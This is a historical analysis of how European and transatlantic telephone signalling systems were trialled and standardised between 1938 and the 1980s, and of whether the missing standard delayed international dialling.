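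At Oslo the engineers found that two of their commissions had grown too large to settle important transmission questions by discussion, so they created two smaller groups for those questions. They also created one sub-commission for rapid operating methods and another for signalling. The transmission groups met in London that December, and the sub-commissions were to meet in Paris around mid-1939.

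Neither meeting took place, and Valensi gives the Second World War as the reason. The war began only in September 1939, so either the meetings had already been delayed or the approach of war stopped them. During the first winter of the war, the committee's secretariat moved from Paris to Vendôme with its most important files, and the laboratory took its most valuable reference instruments to the outskirts of Limoges. Both kept only a very small staff, and their work stopped until after the liberation of Paris in 1944.

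### Starting again, 1945 to 1951

The first assembly after the war met in London in October 1945. Its main business was to restore the lines between European countries, but it also took up the unfinished programme of 1938. The delegates dealt quickly with the operating half of that programme. They answered eight of the questions from Cairo and issued recommendations on matters such as how many circuits a fast manual service needed and when operators should return to booked calls. They also recommended that international accounts be based on the records of the country where a call began, instead of the country that received it.

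Work on signalling had to begin again. Valensi, the general secretary, had updated the Oslo list of technical questions to reflect what the main technical journals had published between 1939 and 1945. The assembly gave the list's questions on semi-automatic telephony and signalling to the 8th commission. In the 1930s the 8th commission had dealt with graphical symbols for telephone diagrams, so in practice this was a new body.

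The committee's studies produced two candidate systems, one using a single tone and the other using two. They differed too much for the engineers to combine them easily, and the choice would be expensive to reverse. Valensi considered it one of the most important decisions the CCIF would ever make, because it would commit administrations for decades and eventually affect nearly the whole international network. At its Paris assembly in 1949, the committee decided to hold large-scale trials in real service before choosing.

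Preparing a fair test took two more years. A special trials commission, known by its French initials as the CEA, included engineers and staff from the operating services. It wrote detailed specifications for both systems, set out how operators would use the trial circuits, and decided what information participants would collect. The Florence assembly approved the programme in October 1951. In 1952 ten European countries agreed to take part and began to build and install the equipment.

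The committee had therefore set the rules of the comparison before it had any results. Administrations that already favoured one design helped decide what evidence everyone would collect on both, which made it harder for the losing side to object to the method later.

### How the trials worked

There were two separate trial networks. The Scandinavian one connected Copenhagen, Helsinki, Oslo and Stockholm. The western European one, according to Valensi's list, connected Amsterdam, Brussels, London, Milan and Zurich. That is only nine cities for ten countries. The tenth country was evidently France, because Valensi uses London to Paris as his example of a trial link and records that the supervising group met in Paris, although Paris is not on his list.

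Each link between two centres had three circuits in each direction for each system, or twelve in all. The whole trial used more than 80 circuits, enough for about seven such links. Connecting every pair of cities within the two networks would have required 21 links and 252 circuits. The trial was large by the committee's standards, but each link had so few circuits that losing one removed a third of a system's capacity in that direction.

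Running both systems between the same cities was a sensible way to compare them. A London operator calling Paris on either system relied on the same French telephone network and much the same kind of line, so a fault there should have affected both about equally. If each route had used only one system, a bad cable on one route could have decided the result.

Each country had its own manufacturer build equipment to the common specification, sometimes with radically different techniques, so the equipment at one end of a circuit had to work closely with equipment of another design at the other end. Valensi reports that this caused extremely few difficulties. This shows that the written specifications were precise enough for engineers who had not worked together to build compatible equipment, though it does not show which system was better.

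M. G. Turnbull, a British Post Office engineer, described the trials and their results in The Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal (1959). The administrations brought the routes into service one at a time between July 1952 and May 1954. After preliminary engineering tests, operators used the circuits for all kinds of public calls, including personal calls, in which the caller asks for a particular person, and calls that needed help from an operator abroad.

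Engineers tested calls that passed through an intermediate country, but the trial network had too few circuits for the operators to route public calls that way. The trials could therefore show much more about how each system handled ordinary calls between two countries than about how it would handle calls through a third.

A working group of nine officials from seven of the participating countries supervised the trials. After a first meeting in Geneva, it travelled to The Hague, Paris, London, Brussels and Zurich between June 1953 and the spring of 1954. Its members sorted out problems between different makers' equipment and reviewed the records of faults and traffic. Every link produced six sets of statistics a month, and the committee's own secretariat analysed them so that no single administration controlled the figures.

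The group also compared the price of equipment for the two systems and the signal energy each put on the line. Valensi describes both studies but does not give their results, and the published conclusion is based on the fault records and the operating services' experience.

### What the results showed

The most direct evidence came from observing attempts to set up calls from the outgoing exchange. The table gives the totals in Turnbull's article.

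| Result of the attempt | One frequency | Two frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 12,860 (77%) | 22,897 (78%) |
| Failed for reasons other than faults | 2,403 (14%) | 4,438 (15%) |
| Failed because of faults | 1,426 (8.5%) | 2,126 (7.2%) |
| Total | 16,689 | 29,461 |

The middle row is a check on the comparison because it presumably consists mainly of engaged lines and unanswered telephones, which have nothing to do with the signalling system. Its two figures are close, which suggests that the systems carried a similar mixture of calls.

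The two-frequency system had a slightly lower fault rate, by 1.3 percentage points. With so many calls, if each had been independent of the others, chance would typically have produced a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point, and almost never one five times as large. A reader with only these totals might reasonably conclude that the two-frequency system was more reliable.

The engineers did not accept that conclusion, for good reasons. Calls on the same circuit are not independent, because one defective part can spoil every call until somebody repairs it. The administrations had also installed the two-frequency equipment first, so the two sets of figures cover different periods, and maintenance staff may have had more time to find that equipment's early faults. The observers also could not separate failures in the international signalling from failures in the receiving country's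 network, so the 8.5% and 7.2% include every failure between the operator's switchboard and the foreign subscriber.

Engineers traced and cleared 185 faults on the one-frequency system and 509 on the two-frequency system, and recorded where each fault was. Turnbull attributes the difference to the two-frequency system's longer period of operation.

| Location of the fault | One frequency | Two frequencies |
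|---|---|---|
| Outgoing end | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Line | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Incoming end | 24.9% | 20.8% |
| National network | 18.9% | 23.8% |
| Not indicated | none | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the faults on both systems were on the line or in the national network, so even perfect signalling equipment would not have prevented them. The equipment at the two ends accounted for 37% of the faults on the one-frequency system and 32% on the two-frequency system.

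If failed calls were divided in the same proportions as the traced faults, equipment at the two ends caused about 3.2% of all one-frequency attempts and about 2.3% of two-frequency attempts to fail, a difference of less than one call in a hundred. This estimate is rough, since a fault on a busy circuit spoils more calls than one on a quiet circuit, but it suggests that the two designs differed little in ordinary use.

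The engineers also looked for faults inherent in the principle of either system, rather than ones caused by loose connections or badly adjusted relays, and found no evidence of any. The operating services were completely satisfied with both systems. The trials established that semi-automatic working was practical between countries with different equipment and languages, which nobody had shown on this scale in Europe before, but Turnbull called them inconclusive as a means of choosing a standard.

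The trials might have been more decisive if they had included transit calls made by the public, for which the one-frequency design was less suited. Without such calls, the administrations had to judge this difference from engineering tests and their own plans.

### The compromise of 1954

The CEA met in Geneva from 17 to 26 May 1954 to draw up its final summary. The last trial routes had opened only that month, so they could not have contributed much. The committee sent the summary to the administrations for comment, and in late September the study groups on operation and signalling met jointly with maintenance specialists to consider the summary and the replies.

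The delegates at this meeting agreed on what semi-automatic equipment should be able to do but could not agree on a single signalling system. According to ITU's minutes, most countries that preferred one frequency attached little importance to transit, the routing of calls through third countries. Most countries that expected to send a significant share of their traffic this way, and wanted transit to develop quickly, preferred two frequencies. The minutes do not list the countries on either side.

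This division suggested a compromise. A direct call between two countries requires only those two to have compatible equipment, so their choice of system matters little to anyone else. A transit call involves at least three countries, and connecting it through the middle exchange would be very difficult if the neighbouring countries used different systems. The countries most attached to the one-frequency system were mostly those that cared least about transit, so they gave up little by accepting the two-frequency system for transit calls.

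The meeting settled on three draft recommendations after long discussions. On 4 October, before the Assembly formally opened, Valensi told a meeting of the heads of delegations that choosing a signalling system would take less time than the programme allowed, because the study groups had already agreed.

The Assembly dealt with the subject on the morning of 7 October, in a session that lasted just over two and a half hours and also covered other switching questions. France proposed changes to the first recommendation, the United Kingdom supported them, and the Assembly accepted them after a comment from the Swiss delegate. The new text justified the decision on the grounds that the operating services considered both systems satisfactory and that the trials "did not afford clear evidence of the superiority of one system over the other".

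The Assembly then unanimously recommended that administrations use one of the two standard systems for semi-automatic calls. Valensi at one point describes the result as the standardisation of "the" voice-frequency signalling system, in the singular, but his own account of the details and the minutes both show that the Assembly kept two. It set different rules for the two kinds of traffic:

- For terminal traffic, the two administrations on a route could use either system. If they could not agree, the one at the outgoing end would decide.
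- For transit traffic, administrations would normally use the two-frequency system. Three or more countries could make a special agreement to use one frequency for transit calls among themselves.

The rule for terminal traffic was workable because the administrations had also decided to operate each semi-automatic circuit in one direction only, to keep the equipment simple and to prevent the two ends from seizing the same circuit at once. Each circuit therefore had a single outgoing end, so it was always clear who could choose the system. Two countries that disagreed could use a different system in each direction.

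In a late addition suggested by the signalling study group, the Assembly also let pairs of administrations send the digits of a terminal call as ordinary dial pulses instead of using either system's special codes.

The second recommendation covered what the exchange receiving a semi-automatic call should be able to do. In the third, the Assembly drew attention to the advantages of semi-automatic operation, which Valensi summarises as lower costs and better service to subscribers. Both passed unanimously. The French delegate then proposed sending a telegram to thank a Captain Legg, who had retired, for his preparatory work. The chairman, Valensi and the leader of the British delegation all praised the spirit in which the delegates had solved a problem on which general agreement had seemed very unlikely.

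The delegates were understandably relieved, but the arrangement they had unanimously approved let each administration keep the system it preferred for most of its direct traffic. They had agreed on a single system only where using two would have caused serious trouble, and even there they allowed exceptions.

### Finishing the specifications

The Assembly had adopted the systems before all their details were written. It gave the sub-committee on rapid operating methods authority to settle the final signal codes, the instructions for operators and the rules for maintaining automatic circuits. A working group with engineers from Belgium, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Switzerland was to write the equipment specifications. The delegates did not have to wait three years for another assembly to approve the results.

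At this stage, the engineers corrected weaknesses found in the trials. They changed the codes of both systems, mainly to protect better against errors and, where possible, to simplify the timing. In the two-frequency system, they swapped the clear-forward and assistance codes.

The one-frequency system changed much more, because the engineers wanted it to offer operators the same facilities as its rival. In the trial version, the same short pulse could mean that the called number was busy or that the subscriber had answered, so the equipment presumably had to distinguish the two meanings by the pulse's place in the sequence. The revised version gave each meaning its own code. It also added a signal confirming that the exchange abroad had received the whole number, which the two-frequency system already had. The one-frequency system that administrations could buy after 1955 therefore differed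 noticeably from the one they had tested, so the trial figures are a less reliable guide to its performance.

The London trial equipment stayed in service, and in 1954 the Post Office added enough to convert the whole Amsterdam route to semi-automatic working. But the Post Office had designed the equipment to compare the two systems, and it was not suitable for large-scale expansion. After the revised specifications appeared in 1955, engineers began to design a much larger London exchange. They chose only the two-frequency system for outgoing calls, as the compromise recommendation allowed, but had to provide both systems for incoming calls because the administrations at the other end chose which to use.

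## Extending automatic calls across oceans, 1956 to 1970

The two signalling systems the CCIF standardised in 1954 worked well on land in Europe but did not suit the telephone cables that began to cross the Atlantic two years later. The organisations running the transatlantic service agreed on another system, which carried its first public calls in 1963, a year before the CCITT recommended it. North America and Europe also had their own systems, and no single standard replaced them.

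### Scarce circuits

Telephone service between London and New York began by radio on 7 January 1927, with one circuit. A three-minute call cost £15, according to *Transatlantic telecom relations* (2001), a lecture by Chapuis, an engineer who had worked for the French telephone service. In 1956 Britain still had only 14 radio circuits to the United States, as the British telephone engineer C. J. Maurer recalled in The Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal (1981).

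The first transatlantic telephone cable, TAT-1, opened in 1956. Its planners wanted it to link London with New York and Montreal. *Transatlantic Telephone Cable System* (1957) states that it belonged jointly to AT&T and one of its subsidiaries, the British Post Office, and the Canadian Overseas Telecommunication Corporation. The ocean section had two cables between Scotland and Newfoundland, each 1,950 nautical miles long and carrying speech in one direction. Together they provided 36 circuits, according to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *1963 TAT-3*.

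Later cables carried more calls but were still expensive. TAT-3, which ran directly from England to the United States, cost $47 million and could carry 138 conversations at once, according to Telephone Museum's *On This Day in Telephone History October 16TH 1963*. That is about $340,000 for each simultaneous conversation the cable could carry.

At such prices, the one-way circuits of Systems No. 3 and No. 4 were wasteful. Circuits reserved for calls from America could stand idle while those for calls from Europe were full, so the owners wanted circuits that worked in both directions.

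### Lending channels to speakers

They also wanted to use the silences in each conversation. A person on the telephone talks for only about 40% of the time, so a channel carrying one person's voice is idle for the rest. Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, developed Time Assignment Speech Interpolation (TASI), which assigned a channel to a speaker only while they were talking. C. E. E. Clinch described the London installation in The Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal (1960).

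When a caller began to speak, a detector picked up the sound within about 5 milliseconds. The equipment then found a free channel and sent a short burst of tones so that the far end would connect the right listener. This took about 20 milliseconds, and the listener lost that much of the first word, which nobody noticed. The speaker kept the channel during pauses unless free channels were running out and someone else needed it.

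The method works only with many channels. Suppose two people share one channel and each talks 40% of the time, independently of the other. Both talk at once 16% of the time, so a fifth of their speech is lost. If 72 people share 36 channels, the same calculation gives a loss of only about 0.25%, because more than half of them seldom talk at once. In listening tests, people could barely notice a loss of 0.5% but objected to 2%.

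The London equipment contained about 9,000 transistors. The Post Office first used it in early April 1960, before testing was complete, because a cable fault had caused a shortage of circuits. The Post Office could then spare only 25 channels, which TASI turned into 47.

TASI treated signalling tones like speech, which caused serious trouble for System No. 4. Losing 20 milliseconds hardly affects a spoken word, but it removes more than half of one of the 35-millisecond tones that make up a System No. 4 digit. The gaps between tones were also a problem. The detector held a channel for about 250 milliseconds after a sound longer than 50 milliseconds, but for only 15 to 30 milliseconds after a shorter one, so it would have released the channel before the next System No. 4 tone arrived. At a busy time, another speaker could then have taken the channel in the middle of a telephone number.

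### How System No. 5 worked

The solution was System No. 5, which used one set of tones to control the line and another to send the telephone number. The CCITT later specified it in the same volume as System No. 4.

When an operator in London calls 870 1234 in Montreal (area code 514), the London exchange first stores the whole number, so that the call does not occupy an Atlantic circuit while the operator is still keying. It then seizes a circuit by sending a 2400 Hz tone. The tone continues until Montreal replies with 2600 Hz to show that it is ready, so it does not matter if TASI cuts off the beginning.

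The two frequencies also made two-way circuits practical. If London is sending 2400 Hz and receives 2400 Hz instead of 2600 Hz, Montreal has seized the same circuit at the same moment for a call the other way. London keeps sending the tone for about 850 milliseconds so that Montreal can detect the collision too. The exchanges can then try again on the same circuit or another.

Nearly all the other line signals, including those for answering and hanging up, also continued until the far end acknowledged them. The exception was the signal an operator used to ask a colleague abroad for help. It was a single pulse of about 850 milliseconds, long enough to work even if TASI cut off the first 500. The designers accepted a slight risk that it would fail because the operator could send it again.

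The exchange sent each digit of the number as two simultaneous tones from a set of six between 700 and 1700 Hz. Six tones form fifteen pairs, enough for the ten digits, two codes for reaching operators, separate start signals for terminal and transit calls, and an end signal.

Each pair lasted about 55 milliseconds, just long enough for the TASI detector to hold the channel through the gap that followed. The call to Montreal needs thirteen signals: the start signal, a language digit, ten digits for the number and the end signal. Sending them takes about a second and a half. System No. 4 would need nearly three seconds to send the same number, not counting the wait for Montreal to acknowledge each digit.

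The designers took the six tones from the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, which already used them in pairs to send numbers within North America. The 2600 Hz line tone was also already in use there. B. W. Moore, writing in the same 1981 issue as Maurer, noted that Systems No. 3 and No. 4 were incompatible with North American signalling as well as TASI.

Moore lists several weaknesses in System No. 5: callers waited too long after dialling, the answer signal was slow, there were few spare signals for new services, and an exchange could send number signals only forwards. The CCITT was also unsure about automatic calls that used several System No. 5 circuits in a row. There was a small chance that the person called would answer, hear nothing and hang up before the speech path was ready.

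### Service before the recommendation

The organisations that needed the system settled its main features themselves. In October 1960 S. Welch, another Post Office engineer, wrote in The Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal that AT&T, the Canadian corporation and the British, French and West German administrations had agreed on the signalling. They planned to start semi-automatic service in mid-1963, with new exchanges in London, New York, Montreal, Paris and Frankfurt. Each organisation could choose its own switching equipment as long as it offered the same international facilities.

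The plans for semi-automatic working on all transatlantic circuits were in effect on schedule by July 1963 (The Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal, 1963). According to Maurer, operators in one country could now complete more than 90% of calls, mostly between London and New York, without help from an operator in the other.

The CCITT adopted what engineers called the Atlantic System as System No. 5 at its Geneva assembly in June 1964. The CCITT counted the traffic of 1963 and 1964 as a field trial, but public use had begun about a year before the formal recommendation. The main agreement had been reached nearly four years before that.

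This was much quicker than the European choice between Systems No. 3 and No. 4, but the negotiation was also easier. Five parties had to agree instead of the whole CCIF, and they already shared expensive cables that needed matching equipment at both ends for semi-automatic operation. The recommendation still gave countries that had not taken part a published specification to build to. Similar service reached Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1966.

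System No. 5 had started without a recommendation, and a recommendation evidently did not guarantee that anyone would adopt a system. In 1938 the CCIF recommended System No. 2, which used tones of 600 and 750 Hz, for semi-automatic circuits. It stayed on the CCITT's list, but the CCITT records that no administration ever used it in international service. An improved version of System No. 5, called No. 5bis, was fully specified later in the 1960s. It did not solve all the problems on Moore's list, no country put it into service, and the CCITT eventually withdrew it.

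### Numbering the world

Automatic calls between continents also needed a wider list of country codes. In 1960 the CCITT gave two-digit codes to the countries of Europe and the Near and Middle East. In 1964 it replaced that list with a worldwide plan.

The first digit of each code indicated one of nine world numbering zones:

| First digit | Main area in the 1964 plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | North and Central America, with parts of the Caribbean |
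| 2 | Africa |
| 3 and 4 | Europe |
| 5 | South America and Cuba |
| 6 | South-East Asia, Australia and the Pacific |
| 7 | Soviet Union |
| 8 | East Asia, with Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos |
| 9 | South Asia and the Middle East |

Europe received two first digits because so many of its countries needed short codes. The CCITT allocated codes of one, two or three digits according to how much it expected each country's population and telephone service to grow. Code length mattered because the CCITT wanted no international number to exceed twelve digits. A number in Canada or the United States has ten digits, so it has eleven with the code 1 and would have had thirteen with a three-digit code.

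Most European countries had to change their codes when the world plan replaced the regional one. France, Britain and West Germany kept 33, 44 and 49, but the new list marks only seven codes in the two European zones as unchanged. Hungary, assigned the three-digit code 402, was among the countries that asked for changes. The assembly referred these requests to a committee.

Politics also affected the list. The assembly included only countries within the jurisdiction of ITU members, under their official ITU names, so it gave a code to the Federal Republic of Germany but not to East Germany.

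The CCITT also could not agree on a common prefix for callers to dial before the country code. National numbering plans already used the digits in different ways, so callers dialled 00 in Switzerland, 91 in Belgium and later 010 in Britain. Maurer reported in 1981 that the rest of the plan was still in use.

### Two regional systems

North American telephone companies already used the Bell tones for automatic and semi-automatic calls between countries on the continent, so they did not need to wait for a world standard. In 1964 the CCITT published a description of this system for information, but it had not studied the system and gave it no number. It later issued a specification under the name R1, with the R standing for "regional".

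European engineers were developing another regional system. Manufacturers and administrations had felt the need for an international agreement since 1957, according to M. Den Hertog's article *Interregister multifrequency-code signalling for telephone switching in Europe* (1963). They were designing exchanges in which shared control equipment set up one call and then moved on to the next, so it needed a fast way to exchange numbers and other information. A summary of the article in *Electrical Communication* (1963), the journal of the manufacturer ITT, says many of Europe's leading administrations had accepted the proposed system.

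The method closely resembles the later standard R2, which also used two tones out of six but had a separate set for each direction, 1380 to 1980 Hz forwards and roughly 500 to 1140 Hz backwards. The sending exchange held each forward signal until it received a reply, which could also indicate what to send next. System No. 5 had no such backward signals for numbers.

Distance explains why the two systems differed on this point. In R2, the start and end of each forward tone and the start and end of the reply must all cross the circuit before the next digit can be sent. On a land line of 1,000 kilometres, these four crossings might take a few hundredths of a second. By satellite, where one crossing takes about 260 milliseconds, they take more than a second, so eleven digits would need over eleven seconds. R2 offered more than System No. 5 on short routes but would have been poorly suited to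 transoceanic ones.

The CCITT standardised R2 for regional use, both within countries and on short international circuits without TASI. Britain first used it in the 1970s, at a new London exchange, and it gradually replaced System No. 4 on routes to Europe. The CCITT had also written rules for converting calls between Systems No. 4 and No. 5, since a call from Italy to New York might need both. A later list of ITU specifications includes R1 and R2 alongside Systems No. 4 to No. 7.

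### When subscribers began to dial

The CCITT noted in 1960 that subscribers were already dialling their own calls on a number of international routes. Traffic rose considerably when a route became automatic. Automating a route required no major changes to the international circuits or the exchanges abroad, because a subscriber's equipment could send much the same signals as an operator's. One difference was that the language digit was set to 0.

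Britain followed a few years later. In The Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal (1961), Maurer put traffic from Britain to the European mainland at about three million calls a year. Four-fifths came from London, and France received the most. The Post Office planned to let Londoners dial the Continent from 1964, using System No. 4.

Automatic service between London and Paris started in 1963, using a temporary arrangement based on AC9, a British domestic system. Equipment for the international systems followed, and in 1964 the service spread to Belgium, West Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and more of France. As with System No. 5, engineers opened a route before the standard arrangement was in place.

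Callers outside London and the other large cities often had to wait longer because many local exchanges needed new equipment to accept up to fifteen digits, three for the British prefix and twelve for the international number. Most of the remaining areas received this equipment during the 1970s.

Subscribers began dialling across the Atlantic around 1970, some seven years after operators did, and their first transatlantic calls used System No. 5. By then, callers were dialling about 58% of all international calls from Britain themselves.

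### Imitated tones and separate channels

System No. 5 used in-band signalling, so an exchange could not distinguish another exchange's tones from imitations. From the 1960s some callers imitated the tones, often with home-made devices known as blue boxes, to take control of lines and make calls without paying. Guard circuits gave little protection against deliberate imitation.

The lasting remedy was to move signalling to a channel callers could not reach. The CCIF had advised against separate channels in 1949, but in 1964 the CCITT began studying a new system, No. 6. By autumn 1965, most of those involved wanted to take all signals off the speech path. Moore gives two reasons: in-band answer signals could cut off the first words of the person answering, and computer-controlled exchanges could work much more efficiently if they sent each other data over one link instead of detecting tones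 on every circuit. Fraud later became another reason to replace the old systems.

The CCITT approved System No. 6 in 1968. A single data link, normally running at 2,400 bits per second, could carry the signals for about 2,000 telephone circuits. AT&T planned its own domestic version at the same time, and the Bell System Technical Journal (1978) describes the two as almost identical.

Adoption was slow because System No. 6 needed computer-controlled exchanges. Britain took part in trials in 1971 and 1972 but put the system into full service only in March 1981, on its routes to the United States. The CCITT had already approved System No. 7, a successor for digital networks, in November 1980. The older systems persisted, and the CCITT was still publishing *Specifications of Signalling Systems Nos. 4 and 5* in 1988.

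## Whether the missing standard delayed automation

The claim that international automation came late because countries could not agree on a standard has two parts: that exchanges could not dial abroad until a common signalling system existed, and that political disputes kept countries from agreeing on one. The first could be true without the second, since engineers might need years to write and test a specification even if governments cared little about it.

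Whether the missing standard delayed automation may also depend on who dialled the call. The 1954 standards were for semi-automatic operation, in which an operator dialled. International dialling by subscribers also required equipment that could charge them for the call.

### Where the sixteen years went

The CCIF created its signalling sub-commission at Oslo in the summer of 1938 and adopted its two standard systems in October 1954, just over sixteen years later. The table breaks this period into stages. Its dates come from Valensi's history, except the date the trial routes opened, which comes from Turnbull's article.

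| Period | Main activity | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1938 to September 1939 | Preparing for the first signalling meeting | 14 | 7% |
| September 1939 to October 1945 | War and the committee's suspension | 73 | 37% |
| October 1945 to October 1946 | Restoring the network and restarting the studies | 12 | 6% |
| October 1946 to October 1951 | Studying designs and writing the trial specifications | 60 | 31% |
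| October 1951 to July 1952 | Building the first trial equipment | 9 | 5% |
| July 1952 to May 1954 | Trials | 22 | 11% |
| May to October 1954 | Decision | 5 | 3% |

The boundaries are rough. Signalling engineers had already met in Paris in June 1946, network repairs continued after October 1946, and some countries were still bringing trial routes into service in 1954.

The war caused the largest share of the delay. If the sub-commission had met in mid-1939 as planned and then needed the same eight years that the work took from October 1946, it would have finished around mid-1947. On that assumption, the war and its immediate aftermath delayed the standard by about seven years.

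The five years of study and specification are harder to judge, but the committee was active during them. Its 1946 assembly set sixteen questions on signalling and switching. They covered the frequencies and the code, how to prevent false signals, whether operators should select a country by a special key or by a number, and whether circuits should work in one direction only. Between May 1947 and May 1949, the engineers responsible met at least seven times, in Paris, London, Stockholm and Scheveningen. A commission to plan the trials was meeting in May 1948, more than a year before the assembly formally decided to hold them.

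The final choice came five years and three months after the decision in July 1949 to hold comparative trials. The disagreement between the supporters of one frequency and the supporters of two probably accounts for much less than that, because even if everyone had accepted a single design in 1949, engineers would still have had to specify it, build it and try it in service.

### Reasons to wait for a standard

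Engineers had linked automatic service to common signals before the war. In 1934 the CCIF asked whether it should fix the frequencies for sending dialled digits, so that automatic service could begin "between neighbouring countries for example". It also asked whether countries could use the same tones to tell callers that a line was busy or ringing.

The case for waiting for a standard was strongest for transit calls. Two countries could design a private system for their own circuits, but they could not use it for calls routed through a third country unless that country adopted the system or converted the signals.

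Equipment from different makers caused a similar problem even on direct routes. Without the CCIF's specifications, the two makers on each trial route would have had to agree on the details themselves, then do the same with the next country's maker.

An administration that bought early also risked having to replace its equipment. The committee itself set twelve signalling and switching questions in 1951 but put off three until the trials ended, because they depended on the choice of system. These three concerned the maintenance of semi-automatic circuits, the position of echo suppressors, and the electrical conditions at the end of a line in an automatic exchange. The British Post Office likewise began designing its larger London exchange only after the revised specifications appeared in 1955.

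Some administrations moved quickly once the CCIF had decided. In January 1955, three months after the assembly, the sub-commission on rapid operating methods planned to record the agreements administrations had already made on semi-automatic links. These administrations may have been waiting for the decision, although some of the agreements may only have extended the trial routes.

### Dialling without a common standard

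Automatic switching was already old by then. Europe's first exchange with dialling opened in Hildesheim in 1908 and let up to 900 callers dial local calls themselves, according to the German inspection company TÜV NORD (2023). Zurich had a semi-automatic switchboard in 1917, and in 1920 the Swiss administration decided to automate the exchanges in all the larger towns, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Please connect me automating our telephone exchanges* (2019).

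The Swiss then extended automatic service between cities. Nokia's *Automatic long-distance switching and national dialling, basle, Switzerland* (1934) dates the first step, between Berne and Biel, to 1930 and the second, in Basle, to 1933. The plan gave each main switching centre a two-digit prefix, such as 05 for Zurich and 06 for Basle, with three-digit prefixes to follow. The administration could do this without the CCIF because it controlled the exchanges at both ends.

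A dialled route between two countries needed both administrations' consent but not necessarily a European standard, as the CCIF recognised in its 1936 question on bilateral agreements. Valensi names no pair of countries that opened such a route before the war, but some may have done so, particularly over the short cross-border circuits that the committee treated as a separate category in 1945. Neighbouring exchanges could have arranged dialling over these circuits locally, and a history of the committee would have had little reason to mention it. A dated example from the 1930s would considerably weaken the claim that automation had to wait for a standard.

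There was also a standard available, since the CCIF had recommended System No. 2 in 1938. The war made its adoption unlikely, but no administration adopted it afterwards either.

The trial routes carried public calls from July 1952, more than two years before the CCIF adopted a standard. Because the routes followed common provisional specifications, they show that service could begin before a standard was adopted, but not that countries could manage without any agreement.

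Stronger evidence comes from 1955, when administrations had a standard but some preferred not to use it. According to Valensi, they wanted to introduce semi-automatic working sooner on certain direct routes. Their national signalling systems were already similar, so they proposed bilateral agreements to use those instead of the CCIF's. The committee worried that a single exchange would end up with a different type of equipment for each route. In October 1955 its sub-commission reviewed the plans and drafted some common terms for such agreements, to keep the European network reasonably uniform. London and Paris also used a national system, a British one, when they opened subscriber dialling in 1963.

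A common standard saved money and trouble on direct calls but was not strictly necessary for them. A country with heavy traffic to two neighbours could afford a special arrangement with each, but hardly with eighteen countries. Such arrangements were easiest between countries with similar equipment, and they did little for calls routed through a third country.

### Too few circuits

By 1934, according to Valensi, a European subscriber waited on average no more than fifteen minutes for a call to another European country. The war destroyed many of the lines that had made this possible. Before the 1945 assembly, the CCIF asked each administration which links it most needed to restore, and suggested ranking them by 1938 traffic. It also asked how many circuits each administration could provide by the end of 1945, by the end of March 1946, and once the network was fully restored.

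Another question was whether to withdraw or restrict some types of call offered in 1938, because circuits would be scarce and many people would be waiting to use them. In these conditions, dialling could not have provided quick service, even if the exchanges had used compatible signalling.

Booking calls suits a shortage of circuits because operators can keep every circuit busy by making callers wait. Quick service needs spare circuits. A group of five circuits could carry almost a quarter less traffic under the CCIF's stricter standard for deferred calls than under its general one.

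Yet scarcity was also a reason to automate. Nokia's *Automatic long-distance switching* (1934) lists better use of the lines among its advantages, along with fewer errors, simpler buildings and no need for an operator at the receiving end. Suppose a three-minute call occupies a circuit for another 30 seconds while operators set it up, and dialling cuts that to 15. Each call then takes 195 seconds instead of 210, so a circuit can carry about 8% more calls. This gain is useful but much smaller than the traffic lost by moving to the stricter standard.

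The shortage seems to have lasted on some routes until the standard was ready. In October 1954 the CCIF concluded that new transmission systems and automatic operation justified a complete revision of international charges. It wanted to delay the new charges until administrations could generally offer the public a service without waiting, which implies they could not yet do so.

### What subscriber dialling still lacked

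Agreement on signals did not let subscribers dial abroad. In October 1956, two years after the CCIF's decision, the foreword to The Post Office Electrical Engineers' Journal's *Jubilee Number* listed subscriber trunk dialling among the projects still under way in Britain. This service, which lets callers dial inland long-distance calls, required no foreign agreement.

Countries also had to agree on how to charge for calls. Callers paid for a minimum of three minutes and then by the minute. Administrations settled their accounts by counting the charges for individual calls. The 1954 assembly asked one study group to propose a simpler system of accounts, based on periodically revised flat rates and meters on the international circuits. It asked another how exchanges could record each subscriber's charges as simply and uniformly as possible.

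These questions were still open in June 1956, when the sub-commission on rapid operating methods considered how to charge for fully automatic calls. Valensi said the matter was already urgent. He thought replacing the accounting system could upset the whole method of charging, and hoped for an answer in 1958.

In 1954 the CCIF expected the European network to become automatic in 1960, six years after it settled the signalling standard. The CCITT found that subscribers were dialling abroad on a number of routes by 1960. The planned interval suggests that much work remained once the standard was in place, and that work would still have been necessary if the standard had come earlier.

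### Comparison with the United States

In the United States, AT&T controlled most long-distance switching and could choose its own signals without consulting a committee of foreign administrations. Its customers began dialling long-distance calls in 1951. Subscribers in London could not dial Paris until 1963.

The lack of an international standard cannot explain all of those twelve years. The British Post Office controlled its own inland network but was still introducing long-distance dialling there in October 1956, so at least five years of the gap had nothing to do with other countries. That leaves at most seven for everything peculiar to international calls, including circuits, charges and accounts as well as signalling.

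Control by one organisation did not by itself determine how early automation began. The Swiss administration had automatic service between Berne and Biel 21 years before AT&T's customers dialled long distance, although the two cities are only about 30 kilometres apart. The size of the network and the equipment already in local exchanges evidently mattered too.

The United States had other advantages that make the comparison imperfect. The war had not damaged its telephone lines, most calls needed no help with languages, and AT&T did not have to settle accounts for domestic calls with foreign governments in several currencies.

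### Evidence of political disputes

The claim that disputes delayed the standard requires evidence that administrations held it up to protect their revenue, their manufacturers or their position in a divided Europe. The war was political, but it was not a dispute about telephone signalling, so it does not support the claim.

They had conflicting financial interests. In 1934 the CCIF was recommending that the exchange at each end of an international line receive 0.80 gold francs (the unit used for international accounts) per call, and each transit exchange 1 gold franc. The terminal exchange's smaller share had to cover staff, equipment and the circuits leading to the exchange, while the transit share covered only the costs of the exchange itself. One of that year's questions was whether the shares should follow costs more closely, which would presumably have reduced the income of transit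 countries. Valensi records the question but does not connect it with the choice of signals.

Administrations also defended their revenue against outsiders, in a dispute that did not concern signalling. In 1954 the CCIF recommended a minimum annual charge of 12 gold francs per kilometre of circuit on public services that owned international telephone links. The administrations feared losing income if such networks carried ordinary commercial calls.

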